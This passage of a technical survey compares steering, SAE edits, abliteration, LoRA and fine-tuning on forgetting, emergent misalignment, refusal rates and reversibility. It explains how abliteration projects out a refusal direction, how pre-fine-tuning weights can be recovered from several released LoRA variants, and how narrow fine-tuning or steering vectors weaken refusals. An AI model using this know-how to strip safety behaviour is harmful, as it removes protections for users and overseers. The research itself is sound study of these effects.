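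| Intervention | Accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Side-effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | 52.99% | 175 | 50 | 0.25 |
| One feature per layer | 55.48% | 697 | 182 | 0.21 |
| One feature per layer, keeping only those that help | 54.70% | 570 | 131 | 0.19 |
| Difference of means | 55.13% | 515 | 186 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.75% | 1,616 | 1,108 | 0.41 |

With one feature per layer, the SAE edit changed 879 answers for a net gain of 515 correct answers, while fine-tuning changed 2,724 for a net gain of 508. The SAE edit was more precise on this test, since fine-tuning turned six times as many correct answers into wrong ones for a similar net gain.

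The table gives less support to the idea that narrow features are the reason. The difference of means, which uses no SAE, had a ratio of 0.27, much closer to the SAE edits than to fine-tuning. The narrowest edit, which used a single feature, was weaker but no more precise. It changed only 225 answers, and its ratio was slightly higher than that of the edit with a feature at every layer.

Part of the gain may also come from the answer format. In one run, forcing the unedited model to choose one of the four letters raised its accuracy to 55.39%, while steering reached 56.32%. If steering mostly turns invalid answers into valid ones, its side-effect ratio will be low almost automatically, because those answers were already wrong. To test this, Cho and colleagues removed every feature whose label concerned formatting or punctuation, and the edit kept 89% of its gain. This is evidence against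 the explanation, although a feature labelled "medical research" could still make a model more likely to answer with a letter.

Results on other tests were less favourable to the SAE edit. On MMLU-Pro, the SAE edit with one feature per layer changed 91 answers and fine-tuning changed 775, but nearly equal shares of those changes were harmful (0.44 and 0.46). Fine-tuning also gained far more accuracy, so the SAE edit was simply weaker. On GSM8K, both interventions lowered accuracy, and the SAE edit had the higher harmful share (0.74 compared with 0.65), though results varied greatly between runs.

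The side-effect ratio also counts only changes on the test that the edit was meant to improve. Cho and colleagues found that features chosen on one test could raise or lower accuracy on another. Features chosen on MMLU raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 14.00% to 19.67% when the model could answer freely. Features chosen on questions about stereotypes, where the text leaves the answer open, lowered it to 11.01%. Counting only the harmful requests that the refusal edit at the start of this section was meant to stop would miss its main side effect, which appears only on harmless requests.

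Testing whether SAE edits are more precise in general would require setting each method to have the same effect on its target, then scoring many unrelated behaviours. Until someone runs that comparison, a low count of changed answers could mean either that an edit is precise or only that it is small. Ong and colleagues' 67 behaviours would suit this test well, but their experiments include neither SAE edits nor fine-tuning.

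## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned?

In Cho and colleagues' test on MMLU, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy but also turned 1,108 correct answers into wrong ones. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on something new gets worse at things it could already do. Fine-tuning can also make a behaviour appear in situations very different from the training examples. Both can happen because the training loss measures the model only on those examples, which leaves the rest of its behaviour free to change.

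### Why training on one task damages another

Consider one weight matrix $W$ and one training example. If the matrix receives the input $x$, the gradient of the loss is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ measures how the loss depends on the matrix's output. A step of gradient descent therefore changes the matrix by $-\eta\,\delta x^\top$. For an input $x_{\text{old}}$ from an earlier task, the output then changes by

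$$\Delta W\,x_{\text{old}} = -\eta\,(x \cdot x_{\text{old}})\,\delta$$

If an input from the old task is at right angles to an input from the new task, fine-tuning on the new input doesn't change the old output. If both inputs have length one and their dot product is 0.3, the old output moves 30% as far as the new one and in the same direction, whether or not that suits the old task. This is hard to avoid in a model that represents many concepts with overlapping directions. The loss doesn't penalize the change either, because the training data contain no examples of the old task.

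Some of these shifts do far more harm than others. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, approximate the rise in the original training loss after a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ as

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply that loss curves. (There is no term proportional to $\Delta\theta$ because the original training ended near a minimum.) Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, and moving the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.005. Forgetting therefore depends on which weights move as well as how far. Doubling the whole update quadruples the damage, as long as the update is small enough for the approximation to hold.

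Replay can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new data so that the loss covers both. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model of supervised fine-tuning. In this model, if old examples make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the data, the best solution gives the old behaviour probability $\lambda$. With no old examples, that probability is zero.

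### RL's Razor

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning even without replay. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task, they used the same prompts for both kinds of training and trained dozens of models with different settings to compare models that scored equally on the new task. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

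As models improved on a new task, their scores on earlier abilities stayed nearly constant with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss in earlier abilities.

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best one was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

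$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task's prompts, predicts how much the model forgets. This is surprising because those prompts include nothing from the earlier tasks. Most of the evidence comes from an image network small enough to retrain many times. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing, while the size of the change in weights or activations explained at most 58%.

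In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variance. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives only a figure of 96%, which makes the relationship in language models seem stronger than it is.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test directly whether reinforcement learning itself protects against forgetting. They worked out which labels would solve the even-or-odd task with the smallest possible KL divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the difference between the two methods seems to come from the answers a model trains on.

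### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, which means that the model trains on answers it has just written. Suppose it can answer a question correctly in two ways, to which it gives probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and gives the remaining 0.5 to wrong answers. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling leaves 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is

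$$0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.1} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution that is always correct is closer to the original. If a supervised dataset always used the less common answer, to which the original model gives probability 0.1, a model that learned to match the dataset would have a divergence of $\log(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$. Both models would score 100%, but the one trained on this dataset would have moved much further from the original.

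The proof extends to a full course of reinforcement learning, but only under assumptions that neural networks don't generally meet. It also uses KL divergence in the opposite order from the formula that predicts forgetting. This matters little in the image network, where KL divergence in the proof's order still explained 93% of the variance in forgetting.

An experiment on the chemistry questions supports the argument. Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning both in training on the model's own answers (on-policy training) and in pushing the model away from wrong ones, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two differences separately. On-policy training preserved earlier abilities better and moved the model less, with or without the push away from wrong answers. Adding that push to training on a fixed dataset didn't help.

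### Does reinforcement learning always forget less?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same result with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights, trained on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. They also attribute the result to on-policy data. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes less computation than writing them at every step. Having the original model write the answers only once was not enough.

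One explanation for why supervised training can disrupt old tasks more than reinforcement learning does is that a language model's probabilities have several separate peaks, some for old tasks and some near the new one. Supervised training can take probability from an old peak to cover the new answers, while reinforcement learning mainly moves the peak it is already sampling from. In a simulation with two peaks, supervised training reduced the overlap with the old task by 0.12, and reinforcement learning left it largely intact. With only one peak, reinforcement learning lost slightly more overlap than supervised training (0.70 compared with 0.64). The explanation therefore depends on language models resembling the two-peak case, which is plausible, but the simulation can't establish it.

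Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, dispute the importance of on-policy data, meaning text written by the model being trained. Comparisons of supervised and reinforcement training change the loss and the kind of feedback as well as the source of the answers. They trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model to match a larger model's next-token probabilities, changing only whether the small model or the large one had written the text. The average score on seven unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at a low step size, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a step size five times as large. The source of the text made much less difference, and the small model's own text usually led to slightly more forgetting.

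This is good evidence that on-policy data alone doesn't protect a model. It is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues varied the training settings and compared models at equal performance. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, lowering the step size reduced forgetting under supervised fine-tuning but left the model short of its best score on the new task, even with more passes through the data. These results are consistent if forgetting depends on how far training moves the model, since small steps and on-policy data can both keep that distance short.

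*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that reinforcement learning causes hardly any forgetting. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on five tasks in a row, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Average accuracy just after training on each task | Average accuracy after all five tasks | Drop (points) |
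|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

Reinforcement learning clearly caused forgetting, but less than supervised fine-tuning did, so the table contradicts only the stronger claim. The KL penalty helped here, although Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit from it across the three model sizes they tested.

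They argue that the penalty uses the wrong prompts. What matters is how far the model moves on the *old* tasks, and the new task can stand in for those only if it is similar enough. They prove that if rewards range from 0 to 1 and answers have at most $H$ tokens, the average reward on an old task changes by no more than

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}$$

where $D_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL divergence per token on that task. With 100-token answers and a divergence of 0.0002, the limit is 0.1, or ten percentage points. At 0.02 the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The bound supports measuring KL divergence on old tasks but is too loose to predict how much a model will forget.

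CPO needs no data from earlier tasks. It finds the weights that changed most during those tasks and penalises later changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights instead left final accuracy at 56.2%, almost the same as with GSPO. This fits the curvature formula, in which the damage depends on which weights change.

KL divergence on the new task didn't fully predict forgetting in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), even though the paper used a model that Shenfeld and colleagues had also used. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and measured how much the training disrupted groups of attention heads that supported earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these groups but learned the new task more slowly.

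### Does LoRA protect earlier abilities?

LoRA limits each weight change to a low-rank matrix, so it may disturb the model's existing abilities less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT-base, a small text model from 2018, on several language tasks in turn. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. However, final average accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%). Since LoRA forgot almost nothing, it must have learned less in the first place.

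Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues reproduced this when they gave each method the step size that worked best on the new task. But when they compared the methods over a range of step sizes on GPT-2, they found that for every saved version of a LoRA run, some fully fine-tuned version had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The same was true of Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics. This result applies when full fine-tuning uses the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as the original training. Full fine-tuning with other optimisers gave a worse trade-off between learning and forgetting.

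*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) also finds that LoRA gives little protection against forgetting when it has learned as much as full fine-tuning. After training on medical questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B had learned 191 new answers and forgotten 264 old ones with full fine-tuning, compared with 193 learned and 286 forgotten with LoRA.

Low rank limits the number of directions in which each matrix can change, but a large change in one of them can still damage the model. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a 14-billion-weight model performed worse than a 1.5-billion-weight model after standard LoRA training. Adding a small KL penalty and mixing in data that approximates the original training data prevented most of the loss, and the model could still learn the new task.

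Forgetting in those experiments tended to get worse as models grew. But *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger models kept more of their safety and helpfulness after training on school mathematics. Model size alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a model will forget.

LoRA still tends to forget less than other methods that train few parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six such methods, including LoRA, and found that LoRA forgot least on average in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, it forgot most, after the selection procedure had picked an unusually high step size for it.

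### Can a steered model forget?

A hook can impair a model while the hook is active, but the model forgets nothing because its weights don't change. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that only 4 of 313 answers were coherent when they used a steering vector at their highest strength. A test of the model in that state would detect almost no knowledge or skill.

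The damage from a hook also doesn't build up, because steering leaves the model's weights unchanged however many conversations it is used in. By contrast, Luo and colleagues' models lost more of their earlier abilities as they were trained on one task after another.

Whether a loss of ability lasts depends on where the change is stored, not on whether gradient training produced it. A LoRA kept as a separate file can cause severe forgetting, but unloading the file ends it. A harmful steering vector added to a model's bias terms would keep impairing the model in every conversation, even if it was computed without gradient training. A lasting drop in scores also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since password-locked models can have hidden abilities that a single example restores.

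### Emergent misalignment

Besides making a model forget old behaviour, fine-tuning can add behaviour that nobody trained. For example, narrow training on bad examples can cause emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues review the research on this effect, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on programming requests answered with insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Other researchers got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Fine-tuning with a rank-one LoRA was enough to cause the effect.

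The loss partly explains why fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model more willing to cause harm in general. Learning to write insecure code and becoming more willing to cause harm both lower the loss on the training examples, and no example shows that the model should remain helpful elsewhere. This doesn't explain why gradient descent would find the general change first, but it suggests why Soligo and colleagues (2026) added a KL-divergence term to the loss to look for a narrower change. Such a term can penalise changes the task doesn't need.

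Cao and colleagues tested whether steering can have the same effect. They took steering vectors from narrowly fine-tuned models and added them to the original models, without changing any weights. With the vector from insecure-code training, all six models gave coherent harmful answers more often than either the unsteered originals or the fine-tuned models. On the main model, the effect appeared in all 16 categories of harmful request, and vectors from training on medical, financial and sports advice also raised the rate. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so adding a vector was not enough by itself to cause the increase.

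How often steering produces harmful answers compared with fine-tuning depends partly on the strength of the steering vector, which is adjustable. Cao and colleagues also tested only direct harmful requests. Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from an ordinary failure to refuse, because a model can still refuse such requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions. Cao and colleagues' results therefore show that the vectors weakened refusals across many subjects, but are weaker evidence that the vectors reproduced the whole change in behaviour. They do cite an earlier experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in which vectors for writing insecure code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended prompts.

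These findings are evidence that steering is not inherently narrower than fine-tuning, although the "+" that Ostermann and colleagues gave difference vectors for specificity might suggest that it is. A vector can carry a broad change even if the data behind it concerned only code, and it may lose the change specific to code. The fine-tuned models' harmful answers often included unrequested code, while the steered models' answers included less of it. This may be because averaging over many prompts keeps the shift they have in common and cancels much of what was specific to each programming task.

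### A hook that is active only during training

Preventative steering combines steering with fine-tuning to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait. It uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). These are difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) or a tendency to hallucinate. In the procedure Lambert describes, a language model is given a description of a trait and writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. The vector comes from comparing the target model's activations when it answers under each kind of prompt.

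Developers can use the resulting vector to predict, from the activation at the last token of the prompt, how strongly the trait will appear in the answer. They can also use it to find training examples likely to strengthen the trait, or subtract it at run time to suppress the trait.

Preventative steering does something that looks backwards. It *adds* the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. A one-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data call for a component of size $t$ along the trait direction. The hook supplies $c$, the weights have learned to supply $w$, and the loss is

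$$L = \tfrac12\,(w + c - t)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = w + c - t$$

Let $t = 5$ and $w$ start at 0. Without a hook, training raises $w$ to 5, and the trait becomes part of the model. If the hook supplies $c = 5$, the gradient is zero from the start and $w$ stays at 0, so the model does not have the trait after the hook is removed. With $c = 8$, training lowers $w$ to −3 to compensate, so the final model shows less of the trait than the original did.

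In this example, training without a hook and subtracting 5 at run time would give the same result as $c = 5$. Real models are less simple, because training changes some activations more than others, while subtracting a constant shifts them all equally. Preventative steering lets the weights adjust to the rest of the data while the hook is present, and the finished model runs without it.

Runjin Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering in follow-up experiments in 2025 because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) noted that such tests measure only capability, and checked whether the method also changes refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy while applying the matching persona vector at a range of strengths. The table compares training without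 the vector to training with it at the highest strength. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, that the model answered. Without the vector, trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

| Training data | Model | Trait score with vector | Attack success without vector | Attack success with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
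| | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points in any set of runs, and the text stayed coherent. Neither measure detected that the hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths where all three models still had trait scores above 96%.

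Attack success may have fallen mostly because the vector kept the hallucination data from weakening refusals, rather than because it made the models safer than they had been. Without the vector, attack success was far higher after training on hallucination data than on sycophancy data, so the hallucination data probably did weaken refusals. Tang and colleagues didn't measure attack success in the original models, so we can't tell whether the vector did more than preserve their existing refusals. Either way, a vector can have side effects through training much as it does at run time, where Ong and colleagues' cross-effect matrix shows how common they are.

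The audit can't show whether preventative steering works better than steering at run time. Subtracting the vectors at run time kept trait scores below 6%, but Tang and colleagues did this to the original models, whose scores started between 4% and 34%. Preventative steering had to counter training that would otherwise raise the scores to at least 89%. Steering at run time can also sharply reduce coherence, which fell to 40% when the hallucination vector was subtracted from Llama but stayed above 89% in every other case.

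For sycophancy, the vector appeared to make Qwen2.5-14B safer, less safe or neither, depending on the test. Attack success on HarmBench didn't change, the harmfulness score on StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and the share of unsafe requests the model answered on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

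## Can each change be undone, and does it last?

Ostermann and colleagues define reversibility as the extent to which one can undo or adjust a change without lasting side effects on the model. They note that researchers rarely measure it because the answer often seems trivial, since fine-tuning is hard to reverse and methods that leave the weights alone are easy to reverse. The answer isn't trivial for abliteration, merged LoRAs and edits to single facts, where it depends on whether one wants back the original weights or only the original behaviour. Restoring the original weights is the strictest standard. It also restores the original behaviour, because the weights and the input determine the probability of each next token. But a model can return to roughly its original behaviour with different weights. Whether a change survives further training is a separate question.

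### Getting the original weights back

A saved copy of the original model undoes any change. The table shows what else would restore the original weights.

| Change | What restores the original weights | How exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | Removing the hook | Exactly |
| LoRA kept as a separate file | Unloading the file | Exactly |
| Steering vector added to a bias | Subtracting $\alpha v$ | Up to rounding |
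| LoRA merged into the weights | Subtracting $BA$ | Up to rounding |
| Partial projection | A formula, given $d$ and the strength $a$ | Up to rounding, with larger errors as $a$ nears 1 |
| Full projection, as in abliteration | Adding back $d(d^\top W)$, if someone saved the row $d^\top W$ | Up to rounding |
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing but a saved copy, or a saved difference of the same size | Exactly, with a copy |

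Removing a hook or unloading a LoRA doesn't undo what the model has already written. While writing, a model usually caches intermediate results for earlier tokens, which its attention blocks read when they process the next one. If someone removes a hook halfway through a conversation, the cache still holds results computed with steering. Clearing the cache and processing the conversation again removes those results, but the steered answers are still in the conversation and can influence what the model writes next.

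### Undoing a projection

Abliteration overwrites the matrices it edits. In the example from Section 2, where $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the edited matrix was

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.96\\-0.48&0.72\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is $0.64 \times 0.72 - 0.96 \times 0.48 = 0$, so the matrix is singular, which means that it has no inverse. The same happens with any full projection. Since $d$ has length one,

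$$d^\top W' = d^\top W - (d^\top d)\,d^\top W = 0$$

The edit sets the part of the matrix that writes along $d$ to zero, whatever that part was before. Many different matrices therefore become the same $W'$. For example, projecting $d$ out of

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.24&-0.36\\0.32&1.52\end{pmatrix}$$

also gives the $W'$ above. Nobody can tell from $W'$ alone which matrix came first, even if they know $d$.

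The missing information is just one row of numbers, $d^\top W$, which in the example is $(0.6, 1.6)$. Anyone who saved it before the edit can compute

$$W = W' + d\,(d^\top W) = \begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.96\\-0.48&0.72\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.96\\0.48&1.28\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each edited matrix needs its own row, with one number per column. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rows for all the matrices that write to the residual stream total about 720,000 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights. So abliteration can be as reversible as a merged LoRA, but only if whoever makes the edit keeps this record.

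A partial projection, with a strength $a$ below 1, doesn't need a record of the row because it only shrinks it:

$$d^\top W' = (1-a)\,d^\top W, \qquad W = W' + \frac{a}{1-a}\,d\,(d^\top W')$$

With $a = 0.5$, the edited matrix in the example is

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}0.82&-0.48\\-0.24&1.36\end{pmatrix}$$

and $d^\top W'$ is $(0.3, 0.8)$, half of the original row. The fraction $a/(1-a)$ equals 1, and adding $d\,(0.3, 0.8)$ gives back the original matrix. At $a = 0.99$ the formula still works on paper, but it makes any rounding error along $d$ 100 times larger, and at $a = 1$ it divides by zero. The amplifying edit doesn't have this problem, since undoing it shrinks errors along $d$ instead. In both cases one has to know $d$ and the strength used for each matrix, and Glass and colleagues used different strengths at different layers in their partial edits.

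### What rounding does to a merge

These formulas assume exact arithmetic, but models often store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values differ by roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of their size. The next value above 1 is about 1.0078, so if merging a LoRA adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the result rounds back to 1. Subtracting 0.003 to undo the merge then leaves the weight at 0.9961 instead of its original 1, because BF16 values are closer together below 1 and 0.997 rounds down.

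*LoRA*, a guide to Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, describes two ways to merge a LoRA into the base model. One keeps the LoRA so that the user can subtract it later, and the other doesn't keep it in memory. If every bit has to match the original, a saved copy of the base model is safer than subtraction.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of a small LoRA survives a merge. They fine-tuned Nvidia's 120-billion-weight Nemotron-3.5 and found that the median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring BF16 values. A weight moves only if the change is at least half a gap, and 2.6% of the weights met this threshold. The merged change was 34% as large overall as the trained one, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.26. When they merged the same LoRA into a compressed release of the model, which uses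 8-bit and 4-bit formats, 7% survived, and none of the 4-bit weights changed.

Losing so much of an update can also affect behaviour. Sandha and colleagues trained an ordinary LoRA on the same data and found that it lost most of its benchmark gains when merged. To prevent this, they round the weights at every training step, so that the training loss is computed on the weights they will release.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compares merged and separate versions of 51 LoRA checkpoints. The two versions gave the same answer to between 92.4% and 99.1% of 3,406 prompts, and most differences in the headline scores were small. But only three checkpoints met the standard set in advance, which required at least 99% agreement and nearly equal scores.

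Rounding is a bigger problem in 4-bit models. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged a LoRA into a 4-bit Llama model by converting the weights to higher precision, adding the LoRA and converting back. Accuracy at sorting banking questions fell from 93.0% to 55.6%. Such models store weights as 4-bit codes multiplied by scales, each of which applies to a block of weights. Their method avoids this loss by training only the scales and rounding them during training, so the merge needs no further rounding. The codes, which make up about 90% of the file, never change, so putting back the old scales restores the original model exactly.

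The other solution is to keep the LoRA separate from the model. The system in *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) stores its LoRA as a 42-megabyte file beside an untouched 4-bit model, with no measurable delay when it generates text. By comparison, a saved BF16 copy of an 8-billion-weight model takes about 16 gigabytes. Undoing full fine-tuning generally requires a full copy of the original model, because every weight may have changed and the changes needn't be low-rank. If the original is public, one can usually download it again.

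### Recovering weights that the developer didn't release

Some developers release only a fine-tuned model and assume that nobody can work back to the original. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, show that this can fail when several released models come from the same original and each has a different LoRA merged into it. For a given matrix, the released versions are

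$$W'_i = W + M_i, \qquad \text{rank}(M_i) \le r$$

where $W$ is the unreleased original and $M_i$ is the $i$-th LoRA's update. One released model isn't enough, because subtracting any low-rank matrix from it gives a possible original. With several, $W$ has to differ from every one of them by a low-rank matrix, which leaves far fewer possibilities. Horwitz and colleagues alternately estimate the shared matrix and the separate updates, using neither training data nor gradients.

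"Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models" shows that the original weights of a Mistral model fine-tuned with DPO can be recovered closely enough that the generated text largely matches the original's. With five fine-tuned versions of an image classifier, the researchers recovered the original almost perfectly. The risk that someone could undo a model's alignment this way was partly hypothetical in 2024, since the researchers knew of no family of foundation models that a developer had aligned with LoRAs and released in several versions. The method relies on low-rank updates, so it doesn't directly apply to full fine-tuning.

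The same idea works exactly for full projections. Suppose someone has two copies of a matrix, one with $d_1$ projected out and the other with $d_2$. Let $c = d_1 \cdot d_2$. The row missing from the first copy is

$$d_1^\top W = \frac{d_1^\top W'_2 + c\,d_2^\top W'_1}{1 - c^2}$$

so each abliterated copy contains what the other lacks. This fails if the directions are the same or exactly opposite, and it is sensitive to rounding if they are close.

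### Restoring the behaviour alone

An approximate repair may be enough when the original weights are unavailable. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed fact edits made with ROME, which adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP matrix. They used singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. They removed the largest pieces because a successful edit has to be strong, so they expected it to appear mainly there.

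On GPT2-XL, removing the 11 largest pieces restored the original next token for 94.5% of the edited facts. The best results on the other models were 80% on both GPT-J and Llama-3-8B and 63% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, about a quarter of the edits still worked after the removal. These differences fit the explanation, because the largest piece in GPT2-XL was nearly identical to the edit (cosine similarity 0.98), while in Llama-3 the similarity was only 0.20 and the edit was spread over several pieces.

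Removing the largest pieces doesn't restore the original matrix, because those pieces also contain some of the original weights. It wouldn't reverse abliteration either, because abliteration removes a piece rather than adding one. Removing the largest pieces also reverses every edit in the matrix, even those someone wants to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns which entries within the largest pieces matter for the unwanted facts and shrinks only those. In one test on GPT2-XL, this method preserved the model's answers on 74% of the other edited facts, while removing the pieces completely preserved 21%.

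Restoring a saved copy of the original model brings back abilities lost in fine-tuning, but it also removes the new ones, which people often want to keep. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) uses SVD to filter out the part of the weight change that seems to cause the damage. Among the repair methods tested, it best balanced recovering old abilities with keeping new ones, and it also restored safety behaviour that fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a more selective method that resets a small share of the weights and checks whether the model can still do its new task.

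A fine-tuned model can regain lost abilities without further changes to its weights. *HyperRepair* (2026) adds a small network that corrects the model's activations for some prompts. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score on their specialist subjects. These are averages, so the repaired models may still answer many individual questions differently from the originals.

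Simpler corrections recover much less. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) compared 14 original models with further-trained versions that had become worse at predicting web text. A fixed bonus or penalty for each token recovered less than 10% of the loss. Adding a uniform sharpening or flattening of the probabilities raised the recovery to as much as 36%, but the same combined correction recovered 29% in a simulation where the damage was random. Even the 36% is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning had caused a simple shift that could be subtracted.

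### Does a weight edit survive later training?

Glass and colleagues tested whether weight edits last through later training for another purpose. They made two edits to each of five chat models. One projected out a refusal direction, fully in the three Llama models and partially in Qwen and SOLAR. The other amplified a direction for brief answers. They then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways, neither designed to undo the edits.

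The supervised training used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers. The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of these, or roughly 260, contain refusals. The reinforcement learning used prompts from a dataset of human preferences, a similarly small share of which are harmful, and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. After training, the researchers measured $R$, the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused, and $L$, the average number of tokens in its answers to 300 requests for a brief explanation.

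| Model | Refusals: original → edited | After supervised training | After RL | Length: original → edited | After supervised training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 → 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 82.2 → 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 → 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 169.8 → 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 → 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 129.6 → 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 → 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 30.8 → 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
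| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 126.5 → 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

They summarise how much of each effect remains with a preservation score,

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \frac{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{ft}}}{R_{\text{base}} - R_{\text{steer}}}, \qquad P_{\text{brevity}} = \frac{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{ft}}}{L_{\text{base}} - L_{\text{steer}}}$$

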